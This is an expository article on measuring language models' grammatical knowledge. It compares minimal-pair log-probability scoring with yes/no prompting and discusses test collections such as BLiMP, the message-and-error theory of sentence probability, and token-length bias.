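# Minimal-pair log-probability scoring versus yes/no prompting for measuring grammatical knowledge in language models

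## The two tests and the terms they rely on

Minimal-pair log-probability scoring and yes/no prompting are the two main ways of measuring what a language model knows about grammar. A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In the first method, a researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical. In the second, the researcher shows the model a sentence and asks whether it is acceptable. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and part of the dispute over whether language models have learned grammar is about which method to trust.

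Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, illustrate English subject-verb agreement with these two sentences (the asterisk is the linguists' mark for a sentence that speakers reject):

- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- \*These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, which makes one acceptable and the other not. In minimal-pair scoring, the researcher feeds each sentence to the model separately, without asking it any question, and calculates the probability the model assigns to that sentence. The model is correct on a pair if the acceptable sentence gets the higher probability.

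In yes/no prompting, the researcher has to write a question. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) used "Is the following sentence grammatically acceptable?", followed by an instruction to respond Yes or No, and then the sentence. The right answers are Yes for the first casserole sentence and No for the second. A researcher can read the word the model writes or use the probabilities behind it to compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Ide and colleagues computed this value for both sentences in a pair and counted the model correct when the acceptable one scored higher. A scoring rule turns probabilities or answers into "correct" or "incorrect". Under this one, a model that leans towards Yes on both sentences can still be right. If the researcher grades each answer separately, the same model gets the second sentence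 wrong.

Another kind of prompting, forced choice, shows the model both sentences at once and asks it to pick the better one. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) class both yes/no and forced-choice answers as metalinguistic judgments, which are answers to questions about a piece of language rather than uses of it.

### How a sentence gets its probability

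A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) trained a network with a vocabulary of 10,000 whole words and replaced every rarer word with a part-of-speech label. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) builds rare words from smaller pieces, so it can represent any word. A current model may well process "casseroles" as two or three tokens.

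At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur gives the probability of the sentence, which is tiny for almost any particular sentence. Suppose, with invented figures and whole words as tokens, that a model gives "These" a probability of 0.002 at the start of a text, then "casseroles" 0.00001, "disgust" 0.0001, "Kayla" 0.0005 and the full stop 0.3. The product is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. If "disgusts" gets a tenth of the probability of "disgust" and nothing else changes, the faulty sentence has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the model is correct on the pair.

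Products like these soon become too small for a computer to store. Two hundred tokens at 0.01 each give 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is below the range of standard floating-point numbers. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which leaves the order of the two sentences as it was. For a sentence s with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the sentence log-probability, or LP, is

LP(s) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

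where the bar means "given". With natural logarithms the invented example gives −35.7 for the good sentence and −38.0 for the bad one. Many papers flip the sign and speak of surprisal, which is negative log-probability: the higher the surprisal, the less the model expected the text.

The sum includes the words after the error. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model could therefore score "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a much more common sequence than "is numerous", even if it did not give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the cats". To check how much this matters, they also compared probabilities at the critical word alone. Averaged over many sentence types, the methods gave broadly similar results, although one of their models, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement when scored on whole sentences. The sums can also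 differ because "disgust" and "disgusts" may split into different numbers of tokens, which adds an extra negative term to one of them. Researchers usually try to correct for this with length normalization, such as dividing LP by the number of tokens.

The formula also assumes a model that works from left to right, whereas BERT (2018) fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *CLiMP*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2021) scored sentences with a Chinese BERT by hiding each word in turn, taking the probability of that word, and multiplying the results. The product can be used to rank two sentences, but it is a different quantity from LP.

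### Grammatical and acceptable

Linguists distinguish grammaticality from acceptability. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of a language, as a formal grammar states them, while its acceptability is how native speakers judge it. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) follow this convention in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. Nobody can observe grammaticality directly, so linguists infer it from acceptability. This inference relies on the hypothesis, stated in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), that speakers tend to find grammatical sentences more acceptable than ungrammatical ones.

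People's judgments tend to match grammaticality, but not always. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) gave 80 English sentences to people and models. When sentences had relative clauses nested inside relative clauses, people agreed with the study's labels only 47.1% of the time, which is below chance. And 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study labels ungrammatical. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) treats such cases as real variation between speakers. Dentella and colleagues attribute human inconsistency to factors such as fatigue and distraction, and argue that models can be informative only about grammaticality because they have no body and no social identity to project.

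The prompts in use blur the distinction. Dentella and colleagues asked whether a sentence was "grammatically correct", Ide and colleagues whether it was "grammatically acceptable", and Hu and Levy whether it was "a good sentence of English". A careful human speaker might answer these questions differently, and it is hard to tell which property a model's "Yes" reflects.

A sentence's probability is also distinct from its grammaticality. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable when he published it in 1957, yet English speakers recognize it as well formed.

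### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and answer questions, first on examples of good responses and often also on people's ratings of its responses. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. Hu and Levy describe three of OpenAI's older models: text-curie-001 was trained only to predict text, text-davinci-002 was also trained on examples, and text-davinci-003 was trained further with reinforcement learning.

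The distinction between base and tuned models matters because yes/no prompting works only if the model answers the question. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as on an exam sheet. Ide and colleagues therefore ended the prompt for base models with "Answer:" and gave tuned models the prompt in the chat format used in their tuning. Sentence probabilities follow directly from a base model's training, but tuning changes them, and Ide and colleagues suspect that a tuned model's raw probabilities no longer fully reflect its grammatical knowledge. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) did find that tuned models performed somewhat worse than their base versions when they compared sentence probabilities.

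### The test collections

Linzen and colleagues started this line of work in 2016 with sentences from Wikipedia. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. They called such a misleading noun an attractor. Their language model got 6.78% of all cases wrong, but it did worse than chance on sentences with several attractors. The same paper tested a precursor of yes/no prompting, in which a network read a complete sentence and labelled it grammatical or ungrammatical, with 2.5% errors. That network was trained on labelled examples, so its score shows what such a network can learn when taught the distinction rather than what it picks up from plain text.

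Natural sentences are hard to control and rarely contain difficult constructions, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs from templates. They also added reflexive pronouns and words such as "ever" that need a negation nearby. Because of these additions, they compared whole sentences rather than single verbs. For example, "No students have ever lived here" and "\*Most students have ever lived here" differ in their first word, but the second becomes ungrammatical only at "ever".

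BLiMP, which came out as a preprint in December 2019 and in a journal in 2020, extended the template method to most of the topics in a syntax textbook. Its successors and neighbours vary in what they hold and in how well a guesser would do:

| Collection | Language | Contents | Score without knowledge of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English | 67 sentence types with 1,000 pairs each, in 12 areas of grammar | 50% |
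| CLiMP | Mandarin Chinese | 16 sentence types with 1,000 pairs each, in 9 areas | 50% |
| SyntaxGym | English | 34 test suites, most with 20 to 30 items | about 25% |
| CoLA | English | 10,657 single sentences | 70.5%, by always answering "acceptable" |
| MultiBLiMP | 101 languages | 128,321 pairs, agreement only | 50% |

BLiMP's sentences are short, averaging under ten GPT-2 tokens according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), and a script filled the templates from a vocabulary of some 3,000 items. The results can be odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the collection for implausible meanings and little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues reply that both members of a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This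 defence of the comparison is fair but perhaps incomplete, because in the MultiBLiMP results the margin in favour of the grammatical version was smaller for sentences that were more surprising to the model.

For BLiMP's human benchmark, twenty people judged five pairs of each type. Individual judgments matched the labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 96.4% of the time. Ide and colleagues give 88.6% as the majority-vote figure and report two models just above it. Those models beat a typical single annotator but remain well short of the majority vote.

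For CLiMP, people agreed with the labels 95.8% of the time, after Xiang and colleagues had dropped one sentence type on which agreement was below 85%. Some labels are still questionable, including some for the *bǎ* construction, in which the object moves in front of the verb. *SLING* (2022) reports that a check of the first 50 pairs found six with the wrong label and at least nine in which both sentences were acceptable. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) introduces ZhoBLiMP, a newer Chinese collection of 35,000 pairs covering 118 sentence types.

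SyntaxGym is an online platform for the test suites from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020). Its scoring is stricter than BLiMP's. It compares surprisal at one critical region instead of over the whole sentence, and an item usually counts as correct only if several inequalities all hold. In a simple agreement suite, "is" must be more probable than "are" after "author", and "are" more probable than "is" after "authors". A model that always favours the more common verb form satisfies only one of these inequalities, so it fails the item. Because both must hold, guessing earns only about 25%, and a SyntaxGym score can't be compared directly with a BLiMP score.

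CoLA is a collection of sentences that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman drew from examples in the linguistics literature. Each sentence has its own acceptability label, and the sentences are not systematically paired. Five doctoral students in linguistics agreed with an average of 86.1% of the labels in a sample. A sentence's probability does not by itself measure its acceptability, so researchers who use CoLA in its original form have to train a classifier on part of it. This makes it difficult to separate the language model's grammatical knowledge from what the classifier learned.

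MultiBLiMP covers many languages by limiting the range of grammar it tests. Jumelet and colleagues took sentences from grammatically annotated databases and automatically changed the number, person or gender of a verb or participle. They first had to establish that the change produces an error. Turkish often uses a singular verb with a plural subject, so a pair built on the English pattern would penalize a model for preferring a grammatical sentence.

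### Asking the models directly

Yes/no prompting became possible only once models could follow instructions. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Dentella and colleagues presented each of their 80 sentences ten times to text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. They reported accuracy not far above chance, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". They concluded that the models lacked the basic human ability to tell possible sentences from impossible ones.

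Hu and Levy objected in the same year that such a prompt tests both whether the model has the generalization and whether it can report on it, so a model can fail without lacking the grammar. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues then paired each of Dentella's sentences with a matching one and compared their probabilities. On this test, models scored close to perfect on most constructions. But Ide and colleagues found that a well-built yes/no method beat plain sentence probabilities for many newer models, which left the choice between the two methods unsettled.

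Minimal-pair scoring requires access to a model's token probabilities, and companies can withdraw that access. OpenAI removed the ability to get arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. When a company offers only a chat window, researchers can run only the yes/no test.

It is unclear which method is more accurate, for which models, and how much of each score reflects bias, towards the sentence with fewer tokens in log-probability scoring and towards "yes" in prompting. The methods may also measure different things. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would still know sentence structure, but it could not answer whether a sentence is grammatical. Evelina Leivada and colleagues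 have argued against relying on minimal pairs because people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from people. Researchers have since examined models' internal states. In an experiment in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), simple classifiers learn to identify grammatical sentences from these states, using training examples in which the grammatical sentences are the improbable ones. If the classifiers' accuracy on new sentences fell to chance, this would mean they had been tracking probability.

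## What a difference in sentence probability says about grammar

Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) contains two claims about probability, only one of which has held up. Chomsky assumed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor its reversal, "\*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore rule out both "on identical grounds" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*), although speakers reject only the reversal. He also predicted that ranking all word sequences of a given length by how closely they approximate English would leave "grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list" (quoted by Hu and colleagues in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*).

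Language models have refuted Chomsky's claim that a statistical model would rule out a grammatical nonsense sentence and its ungrammatical reversal on identical grounds. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ to "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", which follows Chomsky's pattern, and about 2⁻⁹³ to its reversal, so the grammatical order is eight times as probable. Chomsky's prediction that ranking sentences by probability would not separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones still looks right. GPT-2 assigns about 2⁻⁴⁹ to "\*Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to "The ancient crustaceans expired", which makes the ungrammatical string 64 times as probable.

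Of these two comparisons, only the one between the strings about dreaming thoughts is trustworthy, because both strings contain the same five words. The strings about snails and crustaceans share only "the", and "crustaceans expired" is an odd thing to write regardless of its grammar.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues turn this intuition into a simple theory of how text arises. A writer starts with a message, m, and puts it into words. Usually the words follow the grammar of the language (G = 1), and sometimes the writer slips (G = 0). The probability of a string s adds up every route by which someone could arrive at it:

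P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) · P(G | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over all messages m and both values of G. P(m), the message probability, is how likely someone is to want to say m. P(G | m) is the chance of getting the grammar right or wrong when expressing m, and P(s | m, G) is the chance of producing the string s given both.

To keep the sum manageable, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording and each grammatical sentence exactly one message. They treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express two different messages even though both describe the same event. A string is then grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

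When writers make a slip, the resulting string is usually close to what they intended. If ε is the small probability of an error and K is the number of different errors a writer could make at any step, a particular string d errors away from the intended sentence has a probability of about (ε/K)ᵈ.

Take a grammatical sentence s with the message m. Nearly all of its probability comes from people who meant m and got it right. A few may have meant something else and hit on s by mistake, but they add little, so

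P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(m)

Since ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1, and

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

Now take an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from s. Nobody produces it by following the grammar, so all of its probability comes from slips. The people who produced it meant m, or some other message whose correct wording is also one error away. If N is the total probability of these neighbouring messages, m included, then

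P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) · N

Messages two or more errors away contribute as well, but each further error multiplies their share by another ε/K, so Hu and colleagues drop them. To bring P(m) back in, define A = N / (K · P(m)). This gives

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

and subtracting one sentence from the other leaves

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

The message has dropped out. The gap depends only on how rare the error is and on what else lies nearby.

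Suppose that writers make an error in one sentence out of a hundred (ε = 0.01) and that 20 different errors are possible (K = 20). Suppose also that the other neighbours of a faulty string are together as probable as the intended message, so that N is twice P(m) and A is 0.1. Here are the results for a message that people often express and one that they hardly ever do, with invented message probabilities:

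| Sentence | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| These shoes hurt my feet. | 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.0 |
| \*These shoes hurts my feet. | 10⁻¹³ | −29.9 |
| These bagpipes annoy the bishop. | 10⁻¹⁶ | −36.8 |
| \*These bagpipes annoys the bishop. | 10⁻¹⁹ | −43.7 |

The message about shoes is a million times as probable as the one about bagpipes, but in both pairs the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one, a gap of 6.9 in natural-log probability. Across pairs, the faulty sentence about shoes is 1,000 times as probable as the correct one about bagpipes. Hu and colleagues therefore expect probability to do badly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they aren't paired.

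The derivation also assumes that most messages come out grammatical and that the error rate doesn't vary much with the message. (It probably varies a little. Hu and colleagues mention sentences with three clauses nested inside one another, where slips may be more common.) The sentences being compared can't be one slip away from a far more probable message, and messages several errors away can't be probable enough to offset the extra errors. The value of A must be about the same from one pair to the next. Because the theory describes text, it applies to a language model only if the model has learned the distribution of that text reasonably well.

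### Where a pair misleads

The assumption about far more probable neighbours fails in an example from Hu and colleagues' own paper. They combine The/A, moon/moons and emerge/emerges into eight strings, three of which are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

People write about one moon far more often than about several. The string "\*The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moon emerges", so some of its probability comes from failed attempts to write that very common message. In the worked example, ε/K was 1/2,000. If the message about one moon is 5,000 times as probable as the message about several, the faulty string is about 2.5 times as probable as the correct plural, "The moons emerge", even in a model that has learned agreement perfectly.

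It is unclear whether this is a minimal pair. Under Hu and colleagues' formal definition, the faulty string must very probably be a mistaken attempt to express the correct string's message, and here it isn't. Yet they count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, and the total is seven only if every correct and faulty string that differ in a single word count as a pair, which includes this one. The derivation needs the stricter, formal definition.

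This risk arises in agreement pairs whenever the noun is the only word in the subject that marks number. BLiMP's casserole pair is safer because "these" also marks the plural. A writer who meant a single casserole would have to make two errors to write "\*These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

Reflexive pronouns can cause the same problem. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "\*He went to the store herself". The ungrammatical sentence is one error away from both "She went to the store herself" and "He went to the store himself", and people express both of these messages far more often than anything about someone called Cordelia. A model that gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability may still have learned how reflexives work. Comparing the Cordelia sentence with "\*Cordelia went to the store himself" would be a fairer test because both sentences contain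 the unusual name.

Some errors are also more common than others. Futrell gives a ratio of only about 3.25 for "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" against "\*The key to the cabinets are rusty". Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that people often make this mistake after an attractor such as "cabinets". A good model of real text should therefore give the ungrammatical sentence a fair amount of probability, so a small gap is weak evidence that the model's grammatical knowledge is poor.

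### Testing the framework

When a model gets a pair wrong, anyone defending it can therefore claim that the two sentences conveyed different messages. Checking that claim requires a measure of how well the messages match that doesn't rely on the model's probabilities. Hu and colleagues used a separate network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They took the match to be worse when the two embeddings in a pair were further apart.

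They tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs. About 277,000 came from BLiMP, SyntaxGym, the Chinese collections ZhoBLiMP and SLING, and SCaMP, an English collection, half of it plausible sentences and half implausible. They scored the English sentences with GPT-2 and with Llama-3-70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They scored the Chinese sentences with a Chinese GPT-2 and a Chinese version of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters.

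According to the derivation, the log-probabilities of the correct and the faulty sentence should rise and fall together from pair to pair, because both contain log P(m). If probability reflected grammar alone, all faulty strings would have nearly the same tiny probability. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation across collections, models and both languages, and it generally weakened as the embeddings of the two sentences became less similar.

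This is weaker support than it looks, because two sentences that share all but one word will have correlated probabilities under almost any statistical model, even one that only counts how often each word occurs. Pairs with distant embeddings also tend to share fewer words, so the correlation should weaken for them anyway. The result does rule out the view, which hardly anyone held, that probability depends on grammar alone.

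The prediction about human ratings is riskier. Hu and colleagues assume that the acceptability of a sentence also combines two things, the plausibility of its message and the cost of its errors:

Acc(s) ≈ w₁ · log P(m) + w₂ · E

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, and E is the error penalty, d · log(ε/K), which is zero for a correct sentence. In a well-matched pair, the message term cancels in the ratings as it does in the log-probabilities. Pairs with a large gap in log-probability should therefore also have a large gap in human ratings, even though the raters saw each sentence on its own.

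For this test, Hu and colleagues used existing seven-point ratings for 1,883 English pairs from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. The two sentences in a linguist's pair can be loosely matched. For example, one pair combined a sentence about apples that fell "a short fall to the lower deck" with "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers therefore dropped roughly the quarter of pairs whose two sentences differed most in spelling.

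The gap in rating correlated with the gap in log-probability in both languages. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports the same relation for the sentences that Dentella and colleagues used, and Hu and colleagues cite similar results elsewhere, including in a Dutch collection. The theory also implies that the correlation should weaken as pairs match less closely. It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs vary less in how well they match, that Chinese ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese embeddings are poor. Sample size may be a simpler explanation. Hu and colleagues split the 213 pairs into ten groups by distance, leaving at most about twenty in each, which is very few for estimating a correlation.

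### Cold laptops

Every pair in these tests contains one ungrammatical sentence. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that this makes the results look better than they are. They compare inferring ungrammaticality from low probability to detecting too much salt in a dish from diners' faces. If the dishes differ only in salt, the faces will show which one has too much. But too much oregano produces the same grimace, so a grimace alone doesn't show that a dish is too salty.

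Other researchers already use the same probabilities to measure something else, namely whether a model knows that teachers buy laptops and laptops don't buy teachers. Leivada and colleagues therefore asked whether ungrammaticality leaves a mark on surprisal that other kinds of oddity do not. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences and four variants of each, and computed the surprisal in eight models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. One sentence was "John was craving a glass of cold water". The variants replace its last two words:

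| New ending | What changes | Expected rise in surprisal | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | A less frequent phrase | Smallest | Not reliably different from zero |
| cold tears | Pragmatically odd: drinkable, but nobody craves them | Small | Similar to "water cold" in seven models, larger in one |
| cold laptops | Semantically odd: nobody can drink them | Medium | Largest in all eight models |
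| water cold | Ungrammatical word order | Largest | Clearly larger than for "cold beer" in all eight models |

They reasoned that if probability were a proxy for grammaticality, the ungrammatical endings should have stood out. Instead, the semantically odd endings raised surprisal by 2.3 to 4.7 points more than the ungrammatical ones, depending on the model, and the values for all three kinds of oddity overlapped heavily. Differences in the frequency of the final nouns did not explain the pattern.

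Leivada and colleagues also dispute the view that language models have mastered the forms of language but lack knowledge of the world. On that view, "cold tears" should cause no jump in surprisal, because its form is correct. They say that Hu and colleagues have softened their position since 2024 by conceding that message probability can outweigh grammar, but still treat probability as evidence of grammatical knowledge.

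The experiment is narrow, as they acknowledge. It tests one type of violation per condition, and "water cold" follows the normal word order of Spanish, which these multilingual models have also learned. This item may have a further problem because "a glass of water" is a very common phrase, so only the last word of "a glass of water cold" is unexpected.

Still, the result doesn't contradict the message-and-error framework. "Water cold" keeps the message and adds an error, so the drop in log-probability is −log ε − log A. "Cold laptops" contains no error but changes the message to one that hardly anyone would want to express. The drop is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two messages, which has no upper limit. The framework therefore doesn't require an error to lower the probability more than an absurd message does. The expectation that ungrammatical sentences will stand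 out comes from a cruder theory, in which probability measures grammaticality directly, and Hu and colleagues also reject that theory.

The salt analogy also conflates two questions. We can't tell from a grimace what is wrong with an unknown dish, but if a cook changes only the salt and the diner grimaces each time, we learn that the diner can taste salt. A minimal-pair test likewise tests the model, since the researcher already knows which sentence is ungrammatical and wants to find out whether the model's probabilities respond to the difference.

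The objection still holds in one respect, because a drop in probability does not show what caused it. A researcher can attribute the drop to grammar only because the pair was built to differ in grammaticality alone. If the sentences also differ in some other way, the researcher cannot tell from the score.

Sentence probabilities can also differ for strange reasons unrelated to grammar. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of grammatical sentences. One sentence describes something unlikely, such as a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer, and the other something impossible, such as a car getting a parking ticket from a brake. Unlike "explorer", "brake" has an obvious connection to cars. In this hardest version of the test, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger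 models often did worse than smaller ones.

This is also a problem for Hu and colleagues' two-part theory. Few people would want to say that a brake issued a parking ticket, so the message should have a very low probability. Either the models estimate message probability badly, or the association between words is a third factor that the theory leaves out. The effect of this association should largely cancel when both sentences contain the same content words, as in "disgust" against "disgusts", but it won't when a pair swaps one noun for another.

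Leivada and colleagues also say that high surprisal may show only that a model has not seen such a pattern in training, not that it has learned the underlying rule. Comparing probabilities cannot easily settle whether they are right. They call for other methods, including probing a model's internal states with classifiers.

Two groups have since published such work. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The classifier that used the internal states of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, picked the grammatical sentence in 88% of BLiMP pairs, compared with 75% for log-probability per token. The classifiers did worse than log-probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, as one would hope if they track grammar more than likelihood.

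*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* set grammar against probability in one experiment, and classifier accuracy stayed above chance, falling by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 models. Classifiers trained on plausible sentences also lost only about one point, on average, when judging implausible ones. Their accuracy is modest to begin with, averaging about 67% on English in five of the strongest models, and they pick up some general oddness along with grammar. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. Still, both studies make it harder to argue that these models represent only likelihood.

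### Text before the pair

In the minimal-pair tests described so far, each sentence stands alone at the start of a text. This position is unusual because models learn from long documents. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when other sentences come first. They used GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family, all now old, and put the same text of up to about 1,000 tokens before both sentences in each pair.

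Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia made no significant difference to accuracy at any length. Grammatical BLiMP sentences of the same type as the test pair raised accuracy by 15 percentage points or more at the longest lengths, while grammatical sentences of other types raised it by 5 points at most. Ungrammatical sentences that broke the same rule as the ungrammatical test sentence lowered accuracy by 50 to 80 points, to far below chance, with the models consistently giving the ungrammatical test sentence the higher probability. Ungrammatical sentences of other types lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Ungrammatical text reduced accuracy more in the larger OPT models.

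BLiMP sentences of one type look much alike, so Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models were merely copying a template. They added adverbs or whole clauses to the preceding sentences, or put those sentences inside quotations. These changes shifted the words around but kept the relevant structure, and they weakened the effect only slightly.

Hu and colleagues' later framework suggests an explanation. Preceding text changes the probability of each message, but this change cancels within a pair, so a page of Wikipedia doesn't affect the comparison. A page full of agreement errors also raises ε, the probability of an error of that kind. Once ε · A rises above 1, the faulty sentence becomes the more probable one, which would be a reasonable prediction after so many agreement errors.

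A model can make that prediction only if it detects what the earlier errors have in common across sentences with different words. Accuracy near zero after such a text is therefore evidence that the model is sensitive to the rule, although the usual scoring would count it as total failure. Example sentences placed before a pair are part of the test, and ungrammatical ones can reverse its result.

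## Sentence length and tokenization as sources of error

The framework of messages and errors describes strings of words, but a model assigns probabilities to tokens. Every token has a probability below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each additional token lowers LP. In natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.9 lowers LP by only about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.001 lowers it by about 6.9. When the acceptable sentence in a pair has more tokens than the unacceptable one, the extra tokens lower its LP for reasons unrelated to grammar.

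The people who build minimal-pair collections usually guard against this by giving both sentences the same number of words. That is enough only if every word is a single token. Ueda, Mita and colleagues (2024), in *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets*, give a counterexample from a model that splits "vaporized" into "vapor" and "ized":

| Sentence | "That" | "ice" | Verb | Full stop | LP |
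|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That ice vaporized. | −6.0 | −10.1 | −9.8 and −5.3 | −4.9 | −36.0 |
| \*That ice resembles. | −6.0 | −10.1 | −10.6 | −7.9 | −34.5 |

Both sentences have three words, but the acceptable one, with "vaporized", has five tokens and the unacceptable one, with "resembles", has four. The unacceptable sentence gets the higher LP, even though the model does respond to the error. "Resembles" needs an object, so a full stop right after it lowers the LP by 7.9, compared with 4.9 after "vaporized". But the two tokens of "vaporized" lower the LP by 15.1, while "resembles" lowers it by only 10.6, which more than offsets the 3.0 difference at the full stop. (The token figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.)

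Some of the 4.5 lost at the verb is probably due to the word's rarity rather than the split. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, reserve single tokens for frequent strings, so a word that splits is usually rarer and would have a lower probability even as one token. In principle the split itself should not lower the probability, because P("vapor") × P("ized" | "vapor") is the probability of "vaporized". Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that a perfect model would give the same characters the same probability whether or not they had a token of their own.

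Lesci and colleagues used a method from econometrics to measure how much tokenization changes the probability a model assigns to a string. Common tokenizers build their vocabulary one string at a time and stop at an arbitrary size, such as 32,000. Strings just before and just after the cutoff are much alike, except that those before it are single tokens and those after it are split in two. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the split. In models with under 100 million parameters, giving a string its own token raised its log-probability by up to 2.88, making it about 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the effect was around 1, or a factor of 2.7.

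The term "token-length bias" covers three effects. Longer texts really are less probable, words split into several tokens tend to be rare, and models also assign too little probability to strings made of several tokens. A correction based only on the number of tokens can't separate these effects.

The two sentences in a minimal pair often differ in token length. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, the ZhoBLiMP paper, counts such pairs in four languages, using one small model for each language other than Chinese. They make up 14% of the pairs in BLiMP, 20% in its Dutch counterpart, BLiMP-NL, and 56% in a Japanese one, JBLiMP. In ZhoBLiMP the share is between 34% and 42%, depending on the tokenizer. This is partly deliberate, because ZhoBLiMP was designed to include constructions such as ellipsis, where one sentence may have fewer words.

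### How far accuracy shifts

Ueda and colleagues took the BLiMP sentence types in which the two sentences of a pair sometimes differ in token count, roughly half of the 67, and grouped the pairs by which sentence had more tokens. They did the same with two datasets that don't test grammar, COMPS (which things have which properties) and CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes). They scored GPT-2 and three models that, like BERT, fill in hidden words. If length made no difference, accuracy would be about the same in every group.

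| Model and pairs | Equal tokens | Acceptable sentence longer | Acceptable sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, verbs with a dropped object | 59.0% | 15.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-2, irregular verbs ("Aaron broke/\*broken the unicycle") | 94.0% | 11.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2, one type of subject-verb agreement | 97.4% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-2, COMPS (main set) | 66.3% | 49.9% | 81.8% |
| RoBERTa, verbs with a dropped object | 65.3% | 63.1% | 70.3% |

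For GPT-2, length bias can turn a nearly perfect score into one far below chance. Scores on the agreement pairs barely drop, presumably because the correct verb form is so much more probable that one extra token doesn't change which sentence scores higher. Scores fall most when the difference in probability is small or the difference in length is large.

The groups contain different words, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. When the acceptable sentence has more tokens, its distinctive word is probably also the rarer one. Rarity must partly explain the low scores in the middle column.

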